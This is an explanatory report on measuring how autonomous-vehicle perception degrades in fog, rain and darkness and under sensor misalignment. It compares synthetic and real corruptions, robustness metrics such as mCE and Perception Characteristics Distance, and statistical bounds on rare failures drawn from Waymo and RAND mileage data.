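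If a camera is misaligned by 0.5° to one side, the image of a pedestrian 60 m away shifts by 13 pixels, slightly more than the pedestrian's width. Software that combines the camera with a lidar would then match the pedestrian's lidar points to the background beside the pedestrian. When Lambertenghi and colleagues shifted and rotated the lidar data on a real car, the car failed to complete its route at each of the three strengths, even though the obstacle detector had kept 84% of its detections in the recorded data.

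The effect of ageing depends on the weather. If the lidar from the fog table loses 20% of its laser power, the range at which it can detect a person in dark clothes falls from 150 m to 134 m in clear air. In fog with an optical range of 50 m, it falls only from 28 m to 27 m, because the fog weakens the signal so steeply with distance.

Iacomussi distinguishes calibration from the alignment checks that garages perform, which only re-aim the camera. She accepts that nobody can calibrate millions of car sensors individually. Instead, researchers are investigating statistical calibration, which already works for small motion sensors. Engineers would measure a sample of sensors and use the variation among them to estimate the uncertainty for the rest.

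A simulation could then draw the alignment and sensitivity of each virtual car's sensor from the measured spread, instead of giving every car a perfect sensor. Iacomussi's criticism is convincing on measurement grounds, but she gives no figures in the interview for how much a typical aged sensor changes detection.

### Does the synthetic version predict the real one?

The best way to check whether software fog is a good substitute for real fog is to record the same scene in clear air and in real fog, then add software fog of the same measured density to the clear image. Each detector should lose about as much performance in both, and the detectors should rank in the same order. If three detectors lose 4, 8 and 12 points in real fog but 2, 4 and 6 in software fog, a buyer could still use the software results to choose between them, but a visibility limit based on those results would allow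 use in fog that is too dense.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared the ImageNet-C corruptions with real adverse conditions. Their models assign each pixel of a street scene to a class, such as road or person, and were all trained on the same dataset of ordinary conditions. They ran the models on images with synthetic corruptions at severity 3 and on real images of similar places at night and in fog, rain and snow. The table gives the correlation between the models' scores on the two sets of images, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

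| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models, though they acknowledge the weak results for fog and night. The night result is unsurprising, since the brightness corruption in ImageNet-C makes images lighter. It is more surprising that overlaying frost on an image predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did.

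Their conclusion is too strong for a safety test because the real and synthetic images show different scenes, and a correlation does not show whether the losses in accuracy are the same size. A model that is better in all conditions will score well on both sets, which raises the correlation even if the synthetic corruption is unrealistic. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) adjusted for each model's ordinary accuracy and found no synthetic change that correlated highly with all the natural ones.

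The evidence for blur is better. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) collected 1,000 blurry photographs from the internet, and every technique that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these.

Synthetic perturbations may reproduce the drop in performance seen in real conditions, but for a different reason. In AegisBench, all three detectors found nobody at the darkest synthetic level, and only 2 of 759 people were detected in 300 real night images. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained the detectors on milder synthetic darkness, the detectors found 6 to 19 percentage points more people at the darkest synthetic level but did not improve on the real night images.

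Retraining worked better for Lambertenghi and colleagues, who retrained a camera-based steering model on perturbed images and tested it in real conditions with mud, raindrops, glare and wet ground. The retrained model completed all 12 runs, while the original completed one. Both models had learned to drive on the same street, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. The perturbations did not closely resemble the real disturbances, so perturbations that are too unrealistic for measurement can still be useful for training.

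As of February 2026, Kitware listed the comparison of NRTK's perturbations with real degraded images as in progress. It calls the perturbations "indicative rather than authoritative" and advises against using them for regulatory certification.

### From recorded images to a moving car

A realistic perturbation can still give a misleading result if engineers test it only on recorded data, because on the road a steering error changes the next camera images and small mistakes can accumulate. Lambertenghi and colleagues compared 72 perturbations on recordings, then tested a Volkswagen Passat with those that their computer could apply fast enough. The car drove at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars, using either the camera-based steering model or a separate lidar-based system.

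The results on recordings predicted failures on the road only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.56 for the camera system and 0.40 for the lidar system. None of the five camera settings with the largest errors on recordings was among the five with the highest failure rates on the road. On recordings, simulated raindrops caused eight times as much average steering error as a filter that sharpened fine detail. Yet the car completed the route under the strongest raindrops and had a collision under the strongest sharpening.

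The lidar system sometimes lost obstacles for a few frames and then detected them again. The researchers think this disrupted the planning software, which would explain why the car could fail even when the detector kept over 90% of its detections.

Testing on a moving car also limits how realistic a perturbation can be. One detailed snow model took more than 35 seconds per lidar scan, when the limit on the car was 0.2 seconds. The simulated camera fog was also too slow, so nobody drove with it. The study covered one car and one street, and its steering model follows a design from 2016. It is therefore better evidence that there is a gap between the two kinds of test than of its size in a current robotaxi.

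### Sampling and searching

The perturbations so far have imitated things that happen by themselves. An *adversarial* perturbation is one that somebody searches for to make the system fail. The search usually limits how much the image may change, for example by letting no pixel change by more than 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Within that limit, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whichever direction most increases the detector's error.

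Suppose random noise within this limit makes the detector miss one additional pedestrian in 10,000, while a search finds, for 60% of the images, a pattern that makes it miss the pedestrian. Both results can be correct, because random noise almost never forms the harmful pattern but an attacker can produce it deliberately.

Engineers can estimate how often camera noise will make a detector miss an object by sampling the noise as it occurs in real cameras. They can't get that rate by searching for a change to the image, within a set size limit, that causes a miss. If they find one, they know the detector can fail within that limit, which matters if an attacker could make the same change. Such a change may still exist when the search finds nothing, unless a mathematical proof covers every change within the limit.

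Fog changes many pixels by far more than 8 levels, which is one reason resistance to such attacks is a poor proxy for performance in fog. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* found that such resistance correlated best with stability between similar video frames and only weakly with performance on new datasets.

### NIST's study of a stop sign

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) varied the weather and placed obstacles around a stop sign in a driving simulator. They call the obstacles "adversarial", but they chose them from a list (including a parked ambulance, a tree and graffiti) instead of searching for the worst case.

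A simulated car approached the sign at 30 mph, and five general-purpose object detectors each gave a confidence score. The team counted scores below 0.20 as zero and averaged the five. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and not drop below 0.75 after that. This rule is demanding because if four detectors score 0.9 and the fifth misses the sign, the average is only 0.72.

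The first set of tests combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction, for 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. The second set had 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather and more kinds of obstacle. Fog and a low sun were the weather settings with the greatest effect. The detectors passed comfortably in clear weather with no obstructions. The table shows some of the failures, including one from a real car.

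| Conditions | Average confidence at the stopping distance | Distance at which it finally reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | 13.5 m |
| Daytime rain, ambulance partly hiding the sign | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Clear, sign with altered colour and texture | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Thick fog, low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |
| Real car at 25 mph, person partly hiding the sign | About 0 | 13 m |

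In a second real drive, at 10 mph, the average was above 0.75 from 28 m but fell from 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was about 10 m away. It recovered by 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m. A test that recorded only the first detection would have missed the drop.

Vassilev and colleagues also used disagreement among the five detectors as a rough substitute for uncertainty. This measure worked poorly in the 25 mph drive, where all five agreed that there was no sign. The researchers recognise this as a systemic failure, so low disagreement is reassuring only when average confidence is high.

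The study is most useful for identifying which combinations deserve further tests. Its two real drives support the simulation only qualitatively, and its fog setting is a percentage with no stated visibility distance. The authors acknowledge that the simulator simplifies weather and omits motion blur. Even a setting with a proper unit can be unrealistic. One scenario has severe glare with the sun 10° below the horizon, where it could not shine directly into a camera.

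The test also kept the dry-road stopping distance as its pass mark in simulated rain. Using the paper's figures for wet asphalt, the car would need about 51 m to stop, so it could pass the test by recognising the sign at 30 m and still be unable to stop in time.

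## Measures of how performance degrades

A perturbation test gives one score at each severity. These scores, plotted against severity, form a *degradation curve*. Buyers and regulators usually want a single number, but reducing the curve to one number always loses information.

### Four summaries of the same curve

The table gives invented miss rates for two pedestrian detectors, D and E, in clear air and at four fog densities. The extinction coefficients are evenly spaced, and the meteorological optical range (MOR) is about 3 divided by the coefficient.

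| | Clear | Fog 1 | Fog 2 | Fog 3 | Fog 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction coefficient, per metre | 0 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.060 |
| MOR | Unlimited | 200 m | 100 m | 67 m | 50 m |
| Miss rate of D | 4% | 8% | 12% | 16% | 20% |
| Miss rate of E | 2% | 3% | 4% | 9% | 32% |

D gets worse steadily. E hardly changes until the MOR falls below 100 m, then fails quickly. The choice between them depends on the summary:

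| Summary | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in miss rate over the four fogs | 10 points | 10 points |
| Worst miss rate | 20% | 32% |
| Area under the curve, divided by its width | 12% | 8.3% |
| MOR at which the miss rate reaches 5% | 800 m | 91 m |
| MOR at which the miss rate reaches 20% | 50 m | 57.5 m |

The average rise is the same for both because it does not reflect where on the curve the losses occur. It also does not reflect the starting level, which is lower for E. The worst miss rate depends on where the engineers stopped testing. If they had stopped at an MOR of 67 m, the worst miss rate would have been 9% for E and 16% for D.

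The area under the curve includes the starting level, but it gives equal weight to equal distances along the horizontal axis, so it depends on which variable is plotted there. Between MORs of 200 m and 50 m, E's average miss rate is 10.2% if the axis is the extinction coefficient and 6.1% if it is the MOR. The averages differ because the mild stretch from 200 m to 100 m takes up a third of the first axis and two thirds of the second. An engineer can avoid this arbitrary choice of axis by weighting each fog density by how often it occurs in the target operational domain, which gives the average miss rate in fog there.

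For setting an operating limit, the most useful summary is the severity at which the miss rate reaches the maximum allowed. This severity has a physical unit, so a car or a roadside visibility meter can check it. The comparison depends on the allowed miss rate, with E far better than D at 5% and slightly worse at 20%. The summary also does not measure performance beyond the operating limit, where E's miss rate climbs much faster than D's.

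A flat curve makes the crossing point uncertain. If all the miss rates could be one percentage point too high or too low, E reaches 5% at an MOR between 83 and 100 m. D reaches it between 400 m and perfectly clear air, so the test hardly determines D's limit.

Some curves cross the required level more than once. This could happen with the lidar point counts, which fell in artificial rain and partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The first crossing is the cautious limit. The curve also depends on which quantity the engineers plot. Xia and colleagues cite an experiment by Choe and colleagues in which the strength of lidar reflections fell as rain increased from 20 to 40 mm/h, while the number of points hardly changed.

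### Mean corruption error

For image classifiers, the standard summary is *mean corruption error* (mCE), which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced with ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. For each corruption c, such as fog, the evaluator adds up the model's error rates E over the five severities s and divides by the same sum for a reference model, R:

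CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ R(s, c).

The mCE is the average CE over all 15 corruptions, as a percentage. The reference model is AlexNet, a network from 2012, so its own mCE is 100. Dividing by AlexNet's errors prevents the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

A model can improve on this measure and still lose more performance under stress. The table shows invented error rates for one corruption.

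| | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of errors | Sum of increases over clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 44% | 50% | 58% | 68% | 80% | 300 | 100 |
| New model | 20% | 25% | 34% | 46% | 61% | 74% | 240 | 140 |

The new model's corruption error is 240/300 = 80%, an improvement of a fifth. But corruption adds 140 points to its errors and only 100 to those of the reference. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a *relative* corruption error, which subtracts each model's clean error first:

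Relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ [R(s, c) − R(clean)].

Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper prints this formula without the square brackets, so it is unclear whether to subtract the clean error once or at every severity. *DFM-X* (2023), a paper on training-data augmentation, includes the brackets, and the results in Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper fit that version. On the relative measure, the new model scores 140%.

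The same thing happened with real networks:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

JPEG compression is an extreme case. Averaged over the five severities, ResNet-50 misclassified fewer of the compressed images than AlexNet (about 47% versus 60.7%), but compression raised its error rate more (by about 23 percentage points versus 17). Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that, from AlexNet to ResNet, better accuracy explains most of the improvement in mCE and robustness barely changed. The two ResNeXt models improved on both measures.

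The relative measure is misleading on its own. A classifier that answers "toucan" for every image is wrong 99.9% of the time on a balanced test with 1,000 classes, with or without fog, so its relative error is 0, which indicates no degradation. The new model in the invented example makes fewer errors than the reference at every severity, so a buyer should prefer it. Its relative error is still a useful warning that its clean score is a weaker guide to its performance in bad conditions.

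The choice of baseline can change which model has the better mCE, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do". Suppose model X has error rates of 30% on altered brightness and 80% on noise, while model Y has 36% and 72%. With a baseline whose error rates are 50% and 90%, X has the lower (better) mCE, 74 to 76. With a baseline that is always wrong, Y has the lower mCE, 54 to 55. Later papers, including *DFM-X* and *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023), define the measure without specifying the baseline model. Two published values are comparable only if the baseline is the same network with the same parameters.

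The mCE also doesn't measure how stable a model's answers are. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured this separately on short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. When the image was gradually rescaled, ResNet-18's top answer differed in 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames. Adding batch normalisation, a training technique, to the VGG-19 network improved its mCE from 88.9 to 81.6 but made its list of the five most likely answers slightly less stable.

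### Perception Characteristics Distance

Unsteady detections are a particular problem at long range. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, show a detector following a car on a motorway. Its confidence stays above 0.90 at close range but fluctuates beyond 70 m and briefly drops to 0.24. They propose measuring the farthest distance at which detection is still reliable, the *Perception Characteristics Distance* (PCD). The calculation has five steps:

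1. Run the detector on every frame and keep its most confident rectangle of the right class. Multiply the confidence by the overlap with the annotators' rectangle (the shared area divided by the total area the two cover). An overlap of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.75 give a score of 0.6.
2. Plot the scores against distance and fit a smooth curve, μ(x), for the mean score at distance x.
3. Find the distances at which the scatter around this curve changes. For every possible dividing point, a statistical test compares a single variance for all the frames with separate variances on either side. If the best division is significant, split the data there and repeat the test on each part.
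4. Calculate the standard deviation σ within each of the resulting segments.
5. Choose a required score y and a required probability p. Assuming that the scores at each distance follow a normal distribution, the probability of exceeding y is Φ((μ(x) − y)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The PCD is the largest x at which this probability exceeds p.

Suppose two detectors both have a mean score of 0.6 at 60 m, and the required score y is 0.5. The first has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its mean is one standard deviation above y, and it exceeds y in 84% of frames. The second has a standard deviation of 0.2 and exceeds y in 69% of frames. At p = 0.8, only the first passes at 60 m.

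If both detectors' mean scores fall with distance as μ(x) = 0.9 − 0.005x, the first has a PCD of 63 m and the second 46 m. Because the means are identical, the 17 m difference comes entirely from the fluctuations, and a measure based on averages alone would miss it.

The advantage disappears at p = 0.5, where the standard deviation drops out of the calculation and both detectors have a PCD of 80 m. At p = 0.3 it reverses. The steadier detector gets 90 m and the more erratic one 101 m, because larger fluctuations more often lift a poor score above the requirement. Jiang and colleagues use 0.5 and 0.3 in their main illustrations, and they suggest values of 0.1 to 0.3 for emergency braking, where early detection matters most. If the PCD is meant to reward reliability, p should be well above 0.5.

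### The SensorRainFall experiment

Jiang and colleagues tested the measure on SensorRainFall, a dataset they recorded on the Virginia Smart Roads, a test track with towers that produce rain. The dataset contains 1,231 images of a red car and a dummy pedestrian at distances of 4 to 250 m, taken in four conditions (clear daylight, rainy daylight, rainy night, and rainy night under streetlights). Five models drew rectangles around the targets, and five others outlined them pixel by pixel. None of the models was retrained. There were 16 comparisons, one for each combination of target, task and condition.

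For each model, the researchers averaged the PCD over many combinations of y and p and compared the result with average precision, the score that Brophy and colleagues used for detection in rain. The best model was the same by both measures in 11 of the 16 comparisons, a count that matches the lenient version of average precision, which requires an overlap of only half. With the stricter version, the best model differed in seven comparisons, and in an eighth, pedestrians on a rainy night, every outlining model scored zero. The table shows three of the seven.

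| Comparison | Model | Average PCD | Average precision, lenient | Average precision, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the car, clear daylight | Deformable DETR | 104.9 m | 0.947 | 0.511 |
| | Grounding DINO | 92.7 m | 0.777 | 0.553 |
| Detecting the car, rainy night | GLIP | 37.3 m | 0.288 | 0.133 |
| | DyHead | 21.5 m | 0.362 | 0.144 |
| Outlining the pedestrian, clear daylight | Mask2Former | 23.55 m | 0.154 | 0.055 |
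| | ConvNeXt-V2 | 23.45 m | 0.175 | 0.068 |

In daylight rain, Deformable DETR's average PCD for the car fell by 45%, to 57.2 m, while Grounding DINO's fell by only 7%, to 86.6 m. Deformable DETR had the higher PCD in clear weather, so a buyer who tested only in those conditions would have chosen the wrong detector for a rainy region. The ranking by lenient average precision also reverses in rain, so this result supports testing in rain more than it supports using PCD.

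Jiang and colleagues attribute GLIP's better result on the rainy night to higher and steadier scores and to a shorter stretch of complete failure beyond 200 m. Mask2Former leads the third comparison by 10 cm, which is too close to support a ranking because the images are about 75 cm apart on average and the researchers give no uncertainty for the distances.

Averaging also removes much of what makes the PCD distinctive. In the straight-line example, averaging over values of p spread evenly around 0.5 cancels the effect of the fluctuations and leaves only the area under the curve of mean score against distance. The results for the car in daylight fit this explanation. Deformable DETR's mean score in clear weather was 0.487 over a range of about 214 m, and their product, 104 m, is almost exactly its average PCD. In the full results in the supplement to *Perception Characteristics Distance*,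 the plain mean score and the average PCD rank the same model best in 14 of the 15 comparisons with non-zero results, counting one tie. A PCD at one stated y and p, with p above 0.5, would be more informative about reliability.

### How hard did it rain?

The paper's main text gives a controlled rainfall rate of 64 mm/h for all rainy conditions, but the supplement gives two nominal rates, 20 and 40 mm/h, which the team reports verifying with a disdrometer. The main text cites Cowan and Stowe's test report, *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate* (2024), for the 64 mm/h figure, but the report's abstract gives measured averages of 21 and 40 mm/h.

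The lower figures are more credible because they come from measurements during the tests. The 64 mm/h figure may be the track's capacity, since VTTI, which runs the track, advertises rain of up to 2.5 inches (64 mm) per hour in its brochure *Weather Features & Capabilities*. Neither the main text nor the supplement separates the results by rain rate, so the "rainy" images could come from either rate or both.

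The discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking of models tested on the same images, but it prevents anyone from using the distances to set a rain limit. Deformable DETR's 45% loss works out to 0.7% per mm/h if the rate was 64 mm/h, 1.1% if it was 40, and 2.2% if it was 21. The discrepancy also affects comparisons with other datasets, such as RainSense, which covers natural rain of up to 20 mm/h. That is close to the lowest of the three rates and less than a third of the highest.

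The track's rain would differ from natural rain even at the correct rate. Palmer and Stowe (2025), in *Weather Characterization*, found that its drops fall only 10 m and land more slowly than natural ones. The drop sizes were closer to those in steady, widespread rain than in heavy showers. Kinked hoses also changed the flow.

The results for radar show how much the choice of measure can matter. *RainSense* (2025) reports that radar signals changed very little at any rain level, while Cowan and Stowe found that radars lost about 20% of their detection range for vehicles in rain of 40 mm/h. The studies differed in both the rain and the measurements. The RainSense dummies stood 20 and 40 m away, where a radar receives more signal than it needs for detection, whereas the Virginia track allowed tests out to 200 m.

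### What the distance depends on

The PCD depends on the values of the detector's confidence scores, while average precision depends only on their order. If an engineer replaces every confidence with its square root, the rectangles and their order stay the same, and so does average precision. But a rectangle with an overlap of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.49 now scores 0.56 instead of 0.39 and passes a requirement of 0.5. The PCD therefore lengthens, although the detector's range has not improved. This may partly explain GLIP's better result on the rainy night, since DyHead found the car more often by the lenient standard. The dependence is reasonable for a single car whose software brakes at a fixed confidence. In a comparison between models, it makes the ranking doubtful unless their confidence scores have first been calibrated in the machine-learning sense.

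The definition also allows gaps, because it takes the farthest distance at which the probability exceeds p, even if the probability is too low somewhere closer. In NIST's second real drive towards a stop sign, average confidence was high at 28 m but collapsed at about 10 m, and a farthest-distance rule would ignore the collapse. A safer definition would use the farthest distance within which the probability always exceeds p.

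The normal distribution is a poor fit for a detection that flickers on and off. If a detector scores 0.8 in four frames out of five and 0 in the fifth, its score exceeds 0.5 in 80% of frames, but a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives 67%. The method treats successive frames as independent, so it doesn't distinguish scattered misses from one long run of misses. It also keeps only one rectangle per frame, so it ignores false alarms elsewhere in the image.

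SensorRainFall includes only one car and one pedestrian dummy. The dummy wore a plastic poncho that, according to the supplement, created a "halo" and made the dummy easier to see. It has no tests on a clear night, so the effect of rain after dark can't be separated from the effect of darkness. GLIP's average PCD for the pedestrian was 27 m in clear daylight and 35 m in daylight rain. Rain is unlikely to have improved detection, so differences between test runs may be as large as some of the differences between models.

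Distance is still a good unit for such a measure. An engineer can compare a PCD directly with a stopping distance, such as 21 m at 50 km/h. The PCD is also less sensitive than average precision to how the team sampled the road. Half of the pedestrian images in daylight rain were taken from beyond 156 m, compared with 106 m in clear weather. Extra frames at distances where every model fails lower average precision but barely change the PCD.

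The user still has to choose y and p, and a maker could pick values that produce an impressive distance. Fixing both before the test prevents this.

### The measures in draft ISO/IEC 24029-3

ISO (2025) makes a similar demand in a draft standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Voting on the draft had closed by June 2026, when ISO still listed it as under development. It describes five kinds of measure:

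| Measure | Application to the pedestrian detector | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Compare the miss rate in clear air with the miss rate in fog | Pass if the drop is below a threshold |
| Targeted test | Apply one perturbation to many images and count unacceptable changes in the output | Pass if the share of failures is below a threshold |
| Separability | Estimate the smallest change to an image that could alter the decision | Compare models only |
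| Statistical reliability engineering | Estimate the probability that a perturbation within a stated range causes a miss | Pass if the probability is below a critical value |
| Curvature | Measure how curved the set of the network's outputs is | Compare models only |

Three of the measures have a pass threshold, which the evaluator must set in advance based on the task and the conditions of use. The draft gives no numerical values. It requires evaluators to judge each part of the domain against its own threshold and to test meaningful combinations of perturbations. This would prevent a good average from hiding a failure in one condition, such as fog.

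Like relative corruption error, the performance drop can favor a worse detector. With a threshold of 5 percentage points, a detector that misses 30% of pedestrians in clear air and 32% in fog passes, while one that misses 2% and 8% fails. A maker should therefore also have to meet a limit on the miss rate in each condition. Repeating the test at several fog densities would give a degradation curve and a visibility limit, which a single drop cannot provide.

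Under reliability engineering, the draft also mentions the entropy of a model's predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads its confidence over the possible answers. The draft treats low entropy as a sign of robustness, but a network that is confidently wrong also has low entropy, as when all five of NIST's detectors missed the stop sign. Entropy can help find unstable predictions, but it can't replace checking the answers.

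The pass rule for a performance drop does not account for uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is 5 points, and the detector misses 5% of 400 pedestrians in clear air and 9% of 400 others in fog. The drop is 4 points, but its standard uncertainty is 1.8 points if the pedestrians are independent, so the true drop could easily be above 5. The draft also describes paired data, in which each normal example has a counterpart that differs only in the condition under test. Suppose the detector is tested on the same 400 pedestrians in both conditions, and in fog it misses 18 that it found in clear air and finds 2 that it had missed. The drop is again 4 points, but its standard uncertainty is only 1.1 points. With 4,000 pairs and the same proportions, the uncertainty would be 0.35 points, small enough to support a pass.

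## Estimating the rate of rare failures

A test on 4,000 pedestrians is large enough to measure a miss rate of 5%. But if a car's software fails in one encounter in a million, the same test has a 99.6% chance of showing no failures. A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Engineers can learn more by making failures more common in a simulation and then correcting the estimate for the increase.

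### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, we can reject any p for which such a clean result would have had a probability below 5%. The borderline case is

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n. For example, 300 drives through dense fog without a missed pedestrian support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. One failure in the n trials raises the bound to 4.74/n, and two failures raise it to 6.30/n.

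Like repeated frames of one pedestrian, 300 drives past the same dummy on one night count as little more than one trial. The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions tested.

### How many miles would be enough?

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016). Human drivers in the US caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then.

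Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive if some failures did occur:

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
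| Show a rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row follows from random variation in the number of failures. If x failures occur, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96/√x of the estimate on either side, so estimating the rate to within 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 failures. At human drivers' fatality rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles to observe.

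The 11 billion miles in the third row are based on a modest improvement. If driverless cars halved the death rate, the same formula would give about 1.1 billion miles, although its approximation is rough when only six deaths are expected. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concluded that it might be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them were on the road.

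### What driverless fleets have logged

According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the growth at about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, the total would have passed 275 million in July and reached about 320 million by the end of September.

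Passing 275 million miles answers the question about deaths only if no crash was fatal. One death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, and two to 578 million. Waymo's main tables combine deaths with serious injuries, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. The human rate in the RAND report also includes freeways and motorcyclists, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets.

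The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction is 95%. The published figures imply three such crashes where the human rate predicts 58. Chance strongly affects a count of three, but if the human rate is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction still runs from about 85% to 99%.

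Three of the five areas had no serious crashes, and Waymo lists each of them as a 100% reduction. The zero-failure bound shows how much the evidence differs between them:

| Area | Driverless miles | Human rate of serious crashes, per million miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Upper bound on Waymo's rate (3/n), per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 10 | 0.04 |
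| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 1.9 | 0.35 |

The bound is far below the human rate in Los Angeles and barely below it in Austin. In Atlanta it is above the human rate, because a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would still have had a 15% chance of no serious crashes over so few miles. Some serious crashes may also be missing from the data, since Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time.

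*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes how Waymo estimates the human crash rate, starting from state crash records. People do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them before comparing it with its own. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower, rather than 82%.

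Empty cars also lower Waymo's rate of injury crashes per mile without any improvement in the driving, because they have fewer people to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California. Empty cars cannot explain the difference in pedestrian injuries, where Waymo counts 7 injury crashes compared with the 93 expected at the human rate.

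The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Its study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed incidents that a person would probably not have reported to the police, which left 64 Waymo crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. By city, the rate ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

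IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, so they do not contradict each other, but a buyer would get a very different impression of the cars from each one alone. No such comparison is possible for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

### Does a large service record make other tests unnecessary?

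Unlike tests on a list of conditions, a fleet's service record covers each condition as often as it occurs in service, including conditions that nobody thought to list, and it counts actual injuries instead of missed detections. One could therefore argue that a fleet with few injuries over hundreds of millions of miles does not need a separate test in fog of a given density. NetChoice, a technology industry association, relies largely on Waymo's record in its case for driverless cars, but does not call other tests unnecessary. Waymo describes the data as "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case to decide whether its cars are ready.

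The record supports the view in one important respect, because Waymo's performance has carried over well from one city to another. Its injury crash rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across the five areas, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 to 6.71.

Software updates are harder to reconcile with this view, because the 271 million miles come from many software versions and only the current one will be in use from now on. The version behind the school-bus recall was in service for eleven weeks, which is about 42 million miles at 50 million miles a quarter. Even with no deaths, that distance would support only an upper bound of 7.1 deaths per 100 million miles, over six times the human rate. Injury crashes are common enough to monitor, since the current rate implies about 28 in 42 million miles. A version that doubled that rate would be detectable, but only after people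 had been hurt.

Updates often change little, so miles driven before an update can still count toward the estimated failure rate. But deciding how many of them to count requires knowing which situations the update affects, and that requires tests in particular conditions.

New locations can have driving conditions that are absent from the existing record. Waymo plans to expand to Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028, according to El Español. Waymo cautions that the areas where it now operates get practically no snow, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. If 5% of a car's miles in Toronto were in snow, and its injury crash rate in snow were twenty times its present average, its overall rate would nearly double. We can't tell from the existing record whether the rate in snow would be that high or the same as the average.

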